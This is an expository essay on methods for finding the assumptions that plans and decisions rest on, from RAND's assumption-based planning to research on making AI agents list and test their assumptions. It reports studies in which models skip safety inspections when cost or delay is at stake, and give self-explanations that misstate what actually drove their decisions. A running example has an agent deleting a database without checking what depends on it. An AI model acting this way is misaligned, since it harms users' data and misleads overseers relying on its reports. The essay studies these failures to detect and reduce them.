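2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success rests heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly overturn them. The guest's being free is load-bearing in any case, but it is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday.
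3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing. A forecast of rain that morning is one.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as reserving the table or having an unreliable car repaired.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour today whether their car would be available.

The second step is to rank the assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning*, the original report (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's plans. In its example from army doctrine, the army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion, so the assumption was not important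 in this sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they were not.

Dewar's later definition, based on the success of the plan, also covers assumptions the decision doesn't depend on, such as rain for a farmer who would need it for either of two crops. The 1993 definition is the better guide to what a planner should do.

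Checking whether assumptions are vulnerable filters out the remote dangers that the flip test tends to flag. The original report counts an assumption as vulnerable if a plausible event would make it false within the period the plan covers. The assumption that the new data centre won't burn down tonight is load-bearing, but few people would call it vulnerable. If the list is still too long, planners can rank the remaining assumptions by risk, roughly importance times the probability of failure. Dewar and colleagues advised against cutting the list early, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe had once seemed too unlikely to keep on it.

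The researchers also advised planners to find unwritten assumptions by looking for statements in the plan that reflect a choice, then asking what would have to be true of the world for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" reflects a choice because an army could sensibly do otherwise. A promise to produce the best soldiers is less useful for this purpose, since no army sets out to produce bad ones. When the researchers applied this method to a draft of the army's future doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The report prints nine of these as examples, and in retrospect the researchers thought that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important.

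To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the researchers asked 16 colleagues at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the army's role was now. The limit gave them a reason to ask about facts that would change their answer. After seeing everyone's questions, they chose again. In the third round, which 14 people completed, they ranked their questions and explained how each one bore on the army's operations. The researchers matched the results against their list of assumptions and kept four pairs, each consisting of an assumption and a change that would break it. They had no systematic procedure for the matching and described it as a creative process.

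People who wrote a plan have trouble seeing what they left out of it. Dewar suggests giving their list of load-bearing assumptions to somebody new, with a note that these are all the planners could think of, and reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions have been found this way. The plan can also introduce new assumptions. For example, a company that responds to a rival by rebuilding its factory may now depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, an assumption that would not have appeared in any earlier study of the market.

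Signposts are useful when an assumption can't be settled in advance. Dewar and colleagues retell the case of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of the region's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out what a political thaw would look like and who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as an adviser in 1985.

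No controlled trials have tested these methods. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method's worth, and that following a single plan over time couldn't either without a competing plan for comparison. They proposed to judge the method by whether planners found it useful. Dewar later wrote that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economy would keep growing. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market turned before the company had finished doing so. The method found this assumption, but cases its developers chose to report can't show how many others it missed.

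### Checking a judgement

An intelligence analyst usually has to say what is true, and somebody else decides what to do about it. The key assumptions check is designed for that job. It is one of 12 techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), and it has four steps:

1. Write down the current analytic judgement where everyone can see it.
2. State all the premises, including unstated ones, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
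3. Challenge each premise.
4. Keep only the ones that must be true.

*Key Assumptions Check*, a reference note on the technique, recommends doing the check at the start of a project, before finalising any judgement, and whenever a group has worked on an issue for so long that it may have formed a fixed view. The second step lists candidate assumptions, and the last removes those the judgement could survive without, using logic alone and no estimate of likelihood or stakes. An assumption can therefore be key to the judgement without affecting the decision. For example, if a government would evacuate its embassy whether a coup was likely or merely possible, an assumption that determines which of the two the analyst reports would change the report but not the decision to evacuate.

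The primer warns mainly about premises that whole organisations had stopped questioning. Its examples include the beliefs that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that Arab states lacked the coordination for a surprise attack in 1973, and that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes in 2003. People tend to fit new information into the picture they already have, as Mythos 5 did when it took genuine security certificates for props. Experienced analysts may be more prone to this because their picture has worked well for them before.

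The primer illustrates the check with the Washington sniper attacks of 2002, in which an explicit list of assumptions might have kept investigators from narrowing the suspect profile too soon. Much of the search focused on a white van or truck, while the two killers were driving a blue sedan. But it is easy to pick the false premise out of a list in hindsight, and the analysts who would have had to write that list in 2002 believed the premise themselves. Dewar's fresh reader would help here.

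### Finding what two people disagree about

When two people disagree about a plan, the disagreement itself is a clue, because it often comes from an assumption that only one of them makes. Double crux is a procedure for finding it. It comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes a claim A and the other rejects it. They look for a second claim, B, with three properties:

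- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B was false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B was true.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete and easier to check than A.

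The two people first pin down their disagreement by defining terms and choosing a specific case, preferably one about what to do. Each person then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a possible shared crux, they imagine it settled each way and check whether they would change their minds. If they can't investigate it directly, they treat it as the new disagreement and repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or test.

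Suppose the user wants to delete the old database tonight and an engineer wants to keep it. The engineer would agree to delete it once sure that nothing else reads it, and the user would agree to wait if something does. Whether anything else reads the database is then their double crux, and they can search the connection log for the answer without debating the software version or whether the user is reckless.

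The method works poorly for assumptions that matter only in combination. CFAR acknowledges that someone may hold a belief for something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Learning that any one of the eight was false wouldn't change the belief, so none of them is a crux, even though the belief depends on them together. CFAR advises people in this position to say so and carry on as best they can.

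Two people also can't find an assumption that they share. If the user and the engineer both assume that every record reached the new server, they will never argue about it, and they may settle their disagreement about the billing program and then delete the only complete copy of the records. Two people who readily agree could do worse than one careful planner with a checklist.

Double crux also relies on people knowing what would change their minds. CFAR asks them to check by imagining the answer, but an imagined change of mind is still a prediction about oneself. The essay describing the method says there is "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that its teachers had not pinned down, and it asks readers for anecdotes of their attempts. Sabien labels the material in *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, "Preliminary/tentative". CFAR's evidence is the experience of its own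 staff and workshops, and it includes no comparison with two people who simply talk for the same length of time.

### Choosing questions by how far they would move a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, uses probabilities to find cruxes. To build a conditional tree, a forecaster first estimates the probability of an outcome in the distant future. The forecaster then names an earlier event that would substantially change that estimate, supposes it has happened, and looks for another event that would change the new estimate. The result is a branching set of questions, each with one forecast for a yes answer and another for a no.

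A good question has an answer that could change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 10% chance. One event would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Another has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 16%; if it doesn't happen, the forecast would fall to 6%. The forecaster should expect to learn more by asking about the second event, even though the first sounds more like a crux, because the answer would change the forecast by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for the first.

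In 2024, the institute tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction). They then drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views, and eight superforecasters gave forecasts conditional on the answers. The study also measured how informative questions were. The interview questions that would be settled by 2030 scored, on average, nine times as high as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025).

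This is the only study here that scored questions by how much their answers would change a forecast, and the difference is large. But popular questions are a weak comparison, because their writers were not trying to find cruxes. The scores also rely on eight people saying how they would revise a forecast if something happened. Nobody can compare those statements with the forecasters' actual revisions until the answers are known in 2030.

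The institute calls its measure the value of information. Decision analysts use the same name for a quantity calculated from possible actions and their payoffs. The institute's measure includes neither, so a question can score well even if no answer would change what anyone does.

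## Getting an agent to list its assumptions

A premortem gets people to state the assumptions behind a plan, and developers can similarly prompt an agent to list its assumptions. They can ask for the list before the agent plans, after it drafts a plan, just before it takes an action it can't undo, or after it finishes the work.

Before planning, the agent moving the database has only the user's request, so it has to guess which gaps will matter. Once it has a plan, it can see that the last step is a deletion and ask what must be true for that step to be safe. Just before deleting, it knows the exact command and can inspect the current state of both servers. Afterwards, it could list its assumptions most fully, but the old copy would be gone. Listing assumptions after acting is more useful for code, because a developer can still rewrite it.

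### Before planning

In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) look for assumptions in software requirements before anyone designs the software. They define a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything it doesn't state that a competent architect would have to take as true to build it correctly. Their system first uses BERT, a small language model, to pick out up to four words whose meaning seems unclear. A larger model then reasons step by step about each word and writes down the hidden assumption, what could fail if it is wrong, and a question for the analyst. Given "Doctors can update patient records quickly", the system wrote that "quickly" implies 95% of updates finish within 500 milliseconds and asked what response time the hospital had in mind.

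Singh and colleagues built a set of 312 requirements with 847 annotated assumptions. They scored the system by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that were correct) and recall (the share of correct assumptions that were listed). The full system scored 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a language model given only an instruction and 0.46 for a fixed list of vague words. Most of the gain came from showing the model worked examples with their reasoning. However, a language model generated the reference annotations, and an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped moderately with one of them.

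The method depends on finding an unclear word. "Move the database to a new server tonight and delete the old copy" has none, so the method would probably miss the billing program. The model can also produce a new specification instead of an existing assumption. The hospital had probably never assumed the 500-millisecond limit, for example. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model can produce assumptions that look logical but don't need to be settled to build the software.

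### After the work

AssumptionMiner, the system in which Wu has a model list the assumptions in code, works from the finished program. A proposition counts as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

- The prompt doesn't state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would make the code behave differently on some input the prompt allows.

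One prompt asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven-line solution did three things the prompt hadn't specified. It returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stopped at the first pair it found, and returned an empty list if there was none.

The extraction prompt contains the original request and the code, and has two phases. In the first, the model lists every design decision that the request didn't require and names a realistic alternative to each. In the second, it turns each decision into a record with a description, a category, a reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. The six categories are input checks, data format, error handling, storage, performance and security. A separate program then links each record to the lines of code the decision affects.

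Wu tested this on 180 tasks with 676 annotated assumptions. The best combination of open models scored an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.225 for a program that used only the comments in the code. But an answer counted as correct if it named the right category of assumption. For example, if the reference assumption was that a function returns positions and the model's was that it returns a list, the answer would count because both are data-format assumptions. When the description also had to refer to the same decision, the score fell to 0.66. This stricter score is still approximate, because it relies on a measure of text similarity that agreed with a person's judgement on 24 of 30 pairs.

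GPT-4o produced the reference lists using the same extraction prompt, and developers checked them for only 30 of the tasks. The models therefore had to reproduce GPT-4o's lists, which may not include everything a developer would want to know. They did worst on security, where a wrong assumption can do the most damage, although the benchmark has only five security assumptions.

Wu argues that diagnosing the choices a model has made is better than having it ask hypothetical questions beforehand. In a preliminary test on the 30 checked tasks, the two-phase prompt scored 0.59, while a prompt for clarifying questions scored 0.37 because many of the questions concerned choices that did not appear in the code. A plain request for a list of assumptions scored 0.41, so the structure of the prompt helped too. The comparison puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, though, because the answer key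 consists of choices found in finished code, and a useful question about something else can score nothing.

A diagnosis of this kind can miss a false belief that led to the user's request, because the definition covers only gaps in the request itself. In the database move, a script that deletes the old copy behaves as if nothing else reads it. That premise fails the third condition because the user asked for the deletion, so keeping the copy wouldn't satisfy the request.

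Correcting an assumption afterwards can also break something else. When Wu had a model rewrite only the lines that depended on one revised assumption, the new code was syntactically valid in 83% of cases, compared with 100% when the model rewrote the whole function. In most of the failures, the change had disrupted code that depended on another assumption.

### Criticising the plan

At the planning stage, the agent has chosen a course of action but hasn't carried out any of it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, give each plan to a separate copy of the model, which criticises it before the agent starts. The critic looks for three common planning errors, each of which amounts to leaving an assumption unchecked:

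- The agent accepts an answer without confirming that it meets every condition in the task.
- The agent relies on a tool that has already failed or can't do the job.
- The agent trusts a search snippet or summary without reading the page properly.

To find these errors, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 100 question-answering tasks. They kept the 32 tasks with both successful and failed runs, and had a model compare the runs. One task was to name the character played in the last six Harry Potter films by an actor who also had a supporting role in *Sleepy Hollow*. In a failed run, the agent chose Richard Griffiths because he had appeared in both, but he wasn't in all six films. In a successful run, it checked for an actor who was in all six and found Michael Gambon.

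The critic may report at most two errors. For each one, it must quote evidence and explain how the error would affect the task. It then rewrites the plan. If the agent later runs into an obstacle, it can ask for a new plan, which the critic reviews in the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, the agent answered 46.1% correctly without the critic and 58.2% with it. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two established methods in which the agent reviews its work afterwards, both reached 49.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the critic raised the score from 50.3% to 59.4%. Running the GPT-4.1 agent cost 18% more with the critic.

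The GPT-4.1 score fell to 50.3% without the three error descriptions and to 51.5% without the option to replan. Each removal eliminated more than half of the gain, so a general instruction to criticise the plan helped fairly little. The critic reported a serious error in 74% of the plans it examined. Some of those plans were probably good enough, since the agent could answer almost half the questions without any criticism, although many came from runs that were already going badly.

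### Arranging assumptions in a tree

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, studied pairs of simulated household agents that look for objects and carry them to a given place. They noticed that when a model reasons about what to do next, it tends to attach a separate guess to each option, such as that the bathroom cabinet might contain something useful, and never weighs the guesses against one another. Their system, called PCE, has three stages:

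1. A planner chooses an action and writes out its reasoning.
2. A composer takes from that reasoning the uncertain statements that would affect the choice of action, and arranges them in a tree of true-or-false branches up to three levels deep. It can add assumptions of its own. Each path through the tree ends in one action.
3. An evaluator scores each path, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

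In one example, the top of the tree is the assumption that the food is in the living room. If so, the agent should search there. If not, the next assumption is that its partner, Bob, knows where the cupcake is, and the action is to send Bob a message. The score of a path is

*U* = *L* × *G* − *λC*

where *L* is the estimated chance that the path's assumptions are true, *G* is how far the action would advance the goal if they are, *C* is the cost of moving or sending a message, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts.

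With GPT-4o mini, agents using PCE's tree finished ten household tasks in an average of 42.8 steps, compared with 46.8 for the best of four competing systems. PCE averaged 1.7 messages per task, while the competing systems averaged between 6 and 10. In a second environment, PCE agents delivered 87.5% of the objects, compared with 81.3% for the best competitor. PCE also performed best with two other language models.

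The planner took 46.7 steps by itself and 47.3 with a tree but no evaluator. Writing out the assumptions therefore did not help until the system also scored them, although ten tasks are too few to measure small differences. Human experts judged 80.6% of the listed assumptions valid. The evaluator's estimates of likelihood and gain differed from the experts' by about one point on average on a 1-to-5 scale.

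The formula would be dangerous for the database move. It counts the gain as zero if a path's assumptions are false, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a wasted trip to an empty cupboard. Suppose there is a 5% chance that another program reads the old copy. The path that ends in deletion has a likelihood of 0.95 and a high gain, while the path that ends in keeping the copy has a likelihood of only 0.05. The agent would delete the copy, even though deleting it has an expected value of 50 and keeping it has one of 80, because the score leaves out the loss of 900. To include that loss, the evaluator would have to compare each action's outcome on every path.

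### Trying to prove an action wrong

Suppose that a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list on the invitation, and still charge somebody who cancelled by message. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, use this example to argue that an agent should look for evidence against its action. Their system, BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change the agent's environment and takes it through three steps:

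1. **Expect.** The model writes down what the action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. Each must concern a particular part of the agent's code, and the agent must be able to settle it by looking something up.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence without changing anything, and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. If it confirms even one, the agent has to draft a new action.

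The prompt lists possible mistakes to look for: the action may affect the wrong object, cover only some of the objects, use a wrong value, overlook something already in the environment, or omit part of what the user asked for. For example, before deleting the old database, an agent might suspect that the billing program still connects to it and search the log for connections from addresses other than the website's.

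The model has to complete its list of suspicions before it gathers any evidence. Oh and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that a model that raises and checks suspicions at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to resolve easily. Completing the list first also prevents the model from quietly dropping a suspicion.

The researchers tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, in which an agent carries out requests using nine simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without checking and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold, reached 63.5% when the researchers reimplemented it and 69.8% in its developers' paper. BlackSwan also helped with three other models, and it raised the success rate in a simulated online shop from 38.1% to 50.8%.

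An ablation on the harder tasks, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, separated the direction of the search from the timing of the list:

| | List fixed before testing | Concerns formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Ask what the action needs to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only if the model had finalized its list first. But the model completed 48.0% of the tasks without any checking, so most of the improvement came from features that all four versions shared, presumably including the checks. The ablation also didn't measure how easy the concerns were to dismiss. The failed runs provide more direct evidence. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, it had never checked the app where the mistake occurred, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's.

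With three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much.

An agent would need stricter rules than BlackSwan's before deleting anything important. BlackSwan lets an action proceed if the remaining suspicions are deferred. If the billing program connects once a month and the log covers only the past week, the agent can't settle the question, and it will delete the copy. BlackSwan also allows only three redrafts, then runs the last version even if a suspicion has been confirmed. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a recurring suspicion as a reason to ask the user.

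### Good and bad lists

The prompts differ in what they require of each entry and how many entries they allow.

| Method | What each entry contains | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLens (Singh and colleagues) | An unclear word, the assumption, what could fail, a question | Four words |
| PreFlect (Wang and colleagues) | A type of error, quoted evidence, its effect on the task | Two errors |
| PCE (Seo and colleagues) | A true-or-false statement, with an action at the end of each path | Three levels |
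| BlackSwan (Oh and colleagues) | One way the action could fail, the part of the code concerned | Five suspicions |
| AssumptionMiner (Wu) | A choice, its reason, alternatives, confidence, severity | None |

Only the tree requires the model to name an action for each possible answer, which is the most direct way to find out whether an assumption is decision-critical. Without such a requirement, an agent might produce a list like this for the database move:

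- The user wants the move to go smoothly.
- Unexpected compatibility problems may arise.
- The old server runs version 15 of the database software.
- The new database should use the same table names.
- The copying tool did not report an error.

Nobody could act on the first two entries. The version number and the table names are specific, but the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. The last entry looks like a safety check, but it is too easy to pass. The agent has already seen the tool's success message, and reading it again won't reveal a missing record. A better list would be shorter and say what follows from each answer:

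| Assumption | How to check it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only the website reads the old copy. | Search the connection log back past the last invoice run, and ask about programs that run less often. | Keep the old copy and tell the user which program needs it. |
| Every record reached the new server. | Compare the contents of each table on the two servers. | Copy the missing records and keep the old copy until the tables match. |
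| A backup could replace the old copy. | Restore the latest backup on a test machine. | Treat the deletion as permanent, and wait if either of the other checks is incomplete. |

The backup matters only in combination with one of the other assumptions, so an agent that judged each entry separately might leave it out.

A limit on length removes trivia only if the model ranks its concerns well. An agent allowed to report only two problems might choose the version number and the table names, and leave out the billing program. Seo and colleagues found that a fourth level in the tree barely helped, reducing the average from 42.8 steps to 42.4, but more levels may be worthwhile where a missed assumption can destroy data.

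Getting a model to list an assumption is harder when the model never treated it as a choice. Wu's extractor could miss that a program kept its users only in temporary memory, because the relevant line just created an empty container whose name didn't suggest storage. A model also made the opposite error, reporting that login tokens expired after an hour when the code contained no expiry.

A check on proposed actions has a similar gap, because an agent may fail by not proposing a necessary action. This was the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested. To catch it, BlackSwan checks for unfinished work when the agent tries to finish. It rejected the final action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, so this check caught some real omissions but missed most failed runs.

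Methods that draw on an agent's reasoning depend on what the agent writes in it. Opus 4.7 almost never brought up authorisation in the incident replays, so a composer would have had little to extract from its reasoning. Seo and colleagues' composer can add assumptions that the planner never mentioned, and experts judged 76.7% of its entries valid even when the planner's reasoning was vague. The study does not report what share of assumptions the composer missed.

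## Checking whether a model knows what its decision depends on

A model can put an assumption on its list and then act the same way whether or not the assumption holds. It can also leave out the one assumption that decides what it does. A tester can check by comparing the model's account of its decision with a flip test of that decision:

1. Give the model the task and record its decision.
2. Ask what would have to be different for it to decide otherwise.
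3. Make that change, hold the rest fixed, and give the altered task to the same model in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the first two steps.
4. Compare the new decision with the one the model predicted.

In the database move, the agent might decide to delete the old copy and tell the tester that it would keep the copy if the connection log showed the billing program. The tester adds the billing program to the log and runs the task again. If the agent still deletes the copy, it wrongly predicted its own decision. When the model writes the altered task itself, researchers call that task a self-generated counterfactual. The tester can also write the change and ask the model whether it would affect the decision. This can catch a model that wrongly dismisses a fact as irrelevant.

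The context has to be fresh because the earlier conversation shows the model which answer it is supposed to give. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had each model predict from short descriptions whether people earned more than $50,000, then rewrite each description so that its prediction would change. Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer to 67% of its rewrites in a fresh context, and to 99% with the earlier turns still in the context. For some other tasks and models, the earlier turns lowered the rate, so a tester can't simply correct for the bias.

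A model may also decide differently when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each dataset three times. For three of the models, all three runs agreed on 70 to 85% of the datasets. For Qwen3-32B, they agreed on 45% of the datasets with no pattern and 15% of those with a weak one.

Suppose an agent deletes the old copy in 80% of runs, whatever the log shows. One run with the original log and one with the altered log will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the tester may wrongly conclude that the log mattered. Comparing rates over many runs is safer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as making no difference if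 it moved the rate by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

The tester has to repeat the whole run, because taking a majority vote at each step doesn't necessarily make an agent's behaviour stable enough for a single comparison. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), agents ordered stock by majority vote over 10 or even 100 samples, and their results still varied substantially from run to run.

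It also helps to change a premise before the model starts reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a model's second-choice action into its partly written reasoning. This always changed the model's top choice when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A premise might therefore appear irrelevant only because the tester changed it too late.

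### The smallest change that flips a decision

The smallest change that would flip an agent's decision is more informative than a larger one, for the same reason that a switching value is useful in a spending appraisal. Larger changes are easy to name. For example, an agent could truthfully say that it would keep the old database if the new data centre burned down, but a reader would learn little from this about how the agent decides.

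*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used tasks small enough to find that smallest change exactly. Seven models predicted a person's income from age and education, a house's price from its size and number of rooms, or heart disease from four facts about a patient. The researchers asked each model about every possible combination, such as all 1,920 pairs of age and education. This gave them the model's whole decision boundary, which separates the cases where it answers yes from those where it answers no. They could then find the nearest case on the other side and compare it with the one the model proposed.

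They called a proposal valid if it changed the model's answer in a fresh context. For valid proposals, they measured the overshoot as

excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*)

where *z* is the original case, *z*′ is the model's proposal, *z*\* is the nearest case that gets the other answer, and a distance *d* of 1 spans the whole dataset.

When the models could edit freely, they nearly always flipped the decision but made much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped it every time, but overshot by an average of 16% of the dataset's span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

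When the researchers asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid proposals were close to the decision boundary, but most proposals did not reach it. Across all tasks, the models found the nearest case 15% of the time, up from 3%. Rewording the prompts in 20 ways did not help the one model on which the researchers tried it.

An agent that understates how much evidence would change its decision is more dangerous to anyone relying on its answer than one that overstates it. If the agent says that a single unexplained connection would make it keep the old copy, the user may stop worrying about the deletion, when it might actually take ten connections.

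Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with ordinary text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models judged whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another, and then tried to change their own answer by editing the text as little as possible. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success and general ability, perhaps because their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest in this study had one billion.

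Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the prompt. In 12 of 20 settings, the model's edits flipped its answer most often when it could still see the original answer while writing them. Asking the model to first identify the reasons for its answer made the edits smaller and more likely to fall on words that people had marked as relevant. But these edits flipped the answer less often, so the explanations were less accurate even though they looked better.

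The need to test each proposal therefore held across the new tasks and prompts. The study provides little evidence about newer models, because the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models it tested date from 2024. It also couldn't measure overshoot, since nobody can list every possible film review to find the nearest one.

### Deciding whether to inspect

Newer models took part in a test that is closer to an agent's work. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, built a benchmark called SAFE, in which a model plays a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a hospital triage assistant. The model can inspect safety evidence first, or skip the inspection and launch. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Tafveez varied five things:

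- The field was healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery.
- The stated chance that an inspection would find a problem was 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The likely problem had one of four levels of severity, from a mislabelled setting to systematic bias against a protected group.
- Inspecting cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or might trigger a review that could cancel the project.
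- The evidence was a named report on offer, a report that might exist somewhere in the records, or a mass of background material.

These combine into 900 settings, and each of four models was run five times in every setting. When a report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Severity made the most difference. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the likely problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 to 21 percentage points for o3, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.8 inspected in nearly every run at either probability.

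How much the probability of a problem should matter depends on how severe the problem is. Suppose any problem would make the launch fail. Finding it in time avoids a loss of 150 points, so if *p* is the chance of a problem, inspecting is worth 150*p* points, which is 15 at a 10% chance and 105 at 70%. If inspecting deducts 30 or 60 points, a model that cared only about points should skip it at 10% and inspect at 70%. But if the problem is a mislabelled setting that wouldn't stop the launch, inspecting is worth nothing at any probability.

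Tafveez tested what individual decisions depended on by taking runs in which a model had skipped the inspection, changing one thing, and asking the model again. In the runs for the last row of the table, the model had already inspected and chosen to go ahead, with or without a partial fix.

| Change | Decisions that flipped | New explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Make the inspection free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
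| Make the likely problem more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Raise the chance of a problem to 70% | o3 9%, GPT-5.5 19%, Sonnet 4.6 30%, Opus 4.8 66% | 92–97% for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Describe vague background material as a possible report | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Remove the duty to fix what the inspection finds | GPT-5.5 0%, Sonnet 4.6 8%, o3 64% | Often left out |
| Make a known problem harder to reduce | 100% | 100% |

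The models cited probability in their explanations much more than they used it in their decisions. A language model that classified the explanations labelled 92 to 100% of them as weighing expected costs and benefits. The percentages are this high partly because the coding rules gave that label to any comparison, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. But the results for Sonnet 4.6 don't depend on the label. It nearly always mentioned the higher probability and usually skipped the inspection anyway.

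The explanations aren't necessarily false. The cases came from runs in which the model had skipped the inspection, so they probably included many trivial problems and expensive inspections, where a higher probability shouldn't have changed the decision. A model can also mention a factor because it considered that factor and found it insufficient. Still, a reader who took the explanations at face value would overestimate how much the probability mattered.

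The models' failure to mention the framing is harder to defend. Describing the evidence as a possible report added no information about how likely or severe a problem would be, yet it flipped about half to four fifths of the selected decisions, and the models often didn't mention it. A difference in wording is admittedly harder to point to than a number. Tafveez also had to reword the statements about probability and severity to fit the new description, so the framing may not account for the whole effect.

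Each percentage in the table is based on 23 to 45 cases per model, which Tafveez chose because the change might matter there. The figures therefore show that a factor can control a decision, but not how often it does. Across the full benchmark, the form of the evidence made no difference in 74 to 97% of matched settings.

A separate experiment with 50 scenarios tested whether models avoid evidence because they would rather not know. When inspecting was free and created no duties, all four models inspected every time. Deducting 60 points for inspecting cut the rate to 18% for o3 and 72% for Opus 4.8. When inspecting was free but created a duty to fix any problem, which might delay or cancel the project, o3 inspected 40% of the time. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the mention of delay and cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86%. The possibility of delay or cancellation therefore deterred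 o3 much more than the duty itself. When models explained why they skipped inspection, none described ignorance as useful, although a model could have such a motive without stating it.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An incomplete explanation may still be useful if it helps a person predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. To test this, researchers show the model's decision and a changed input to an observer, usually another language model. The observer predicts the model's new answer, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

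Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

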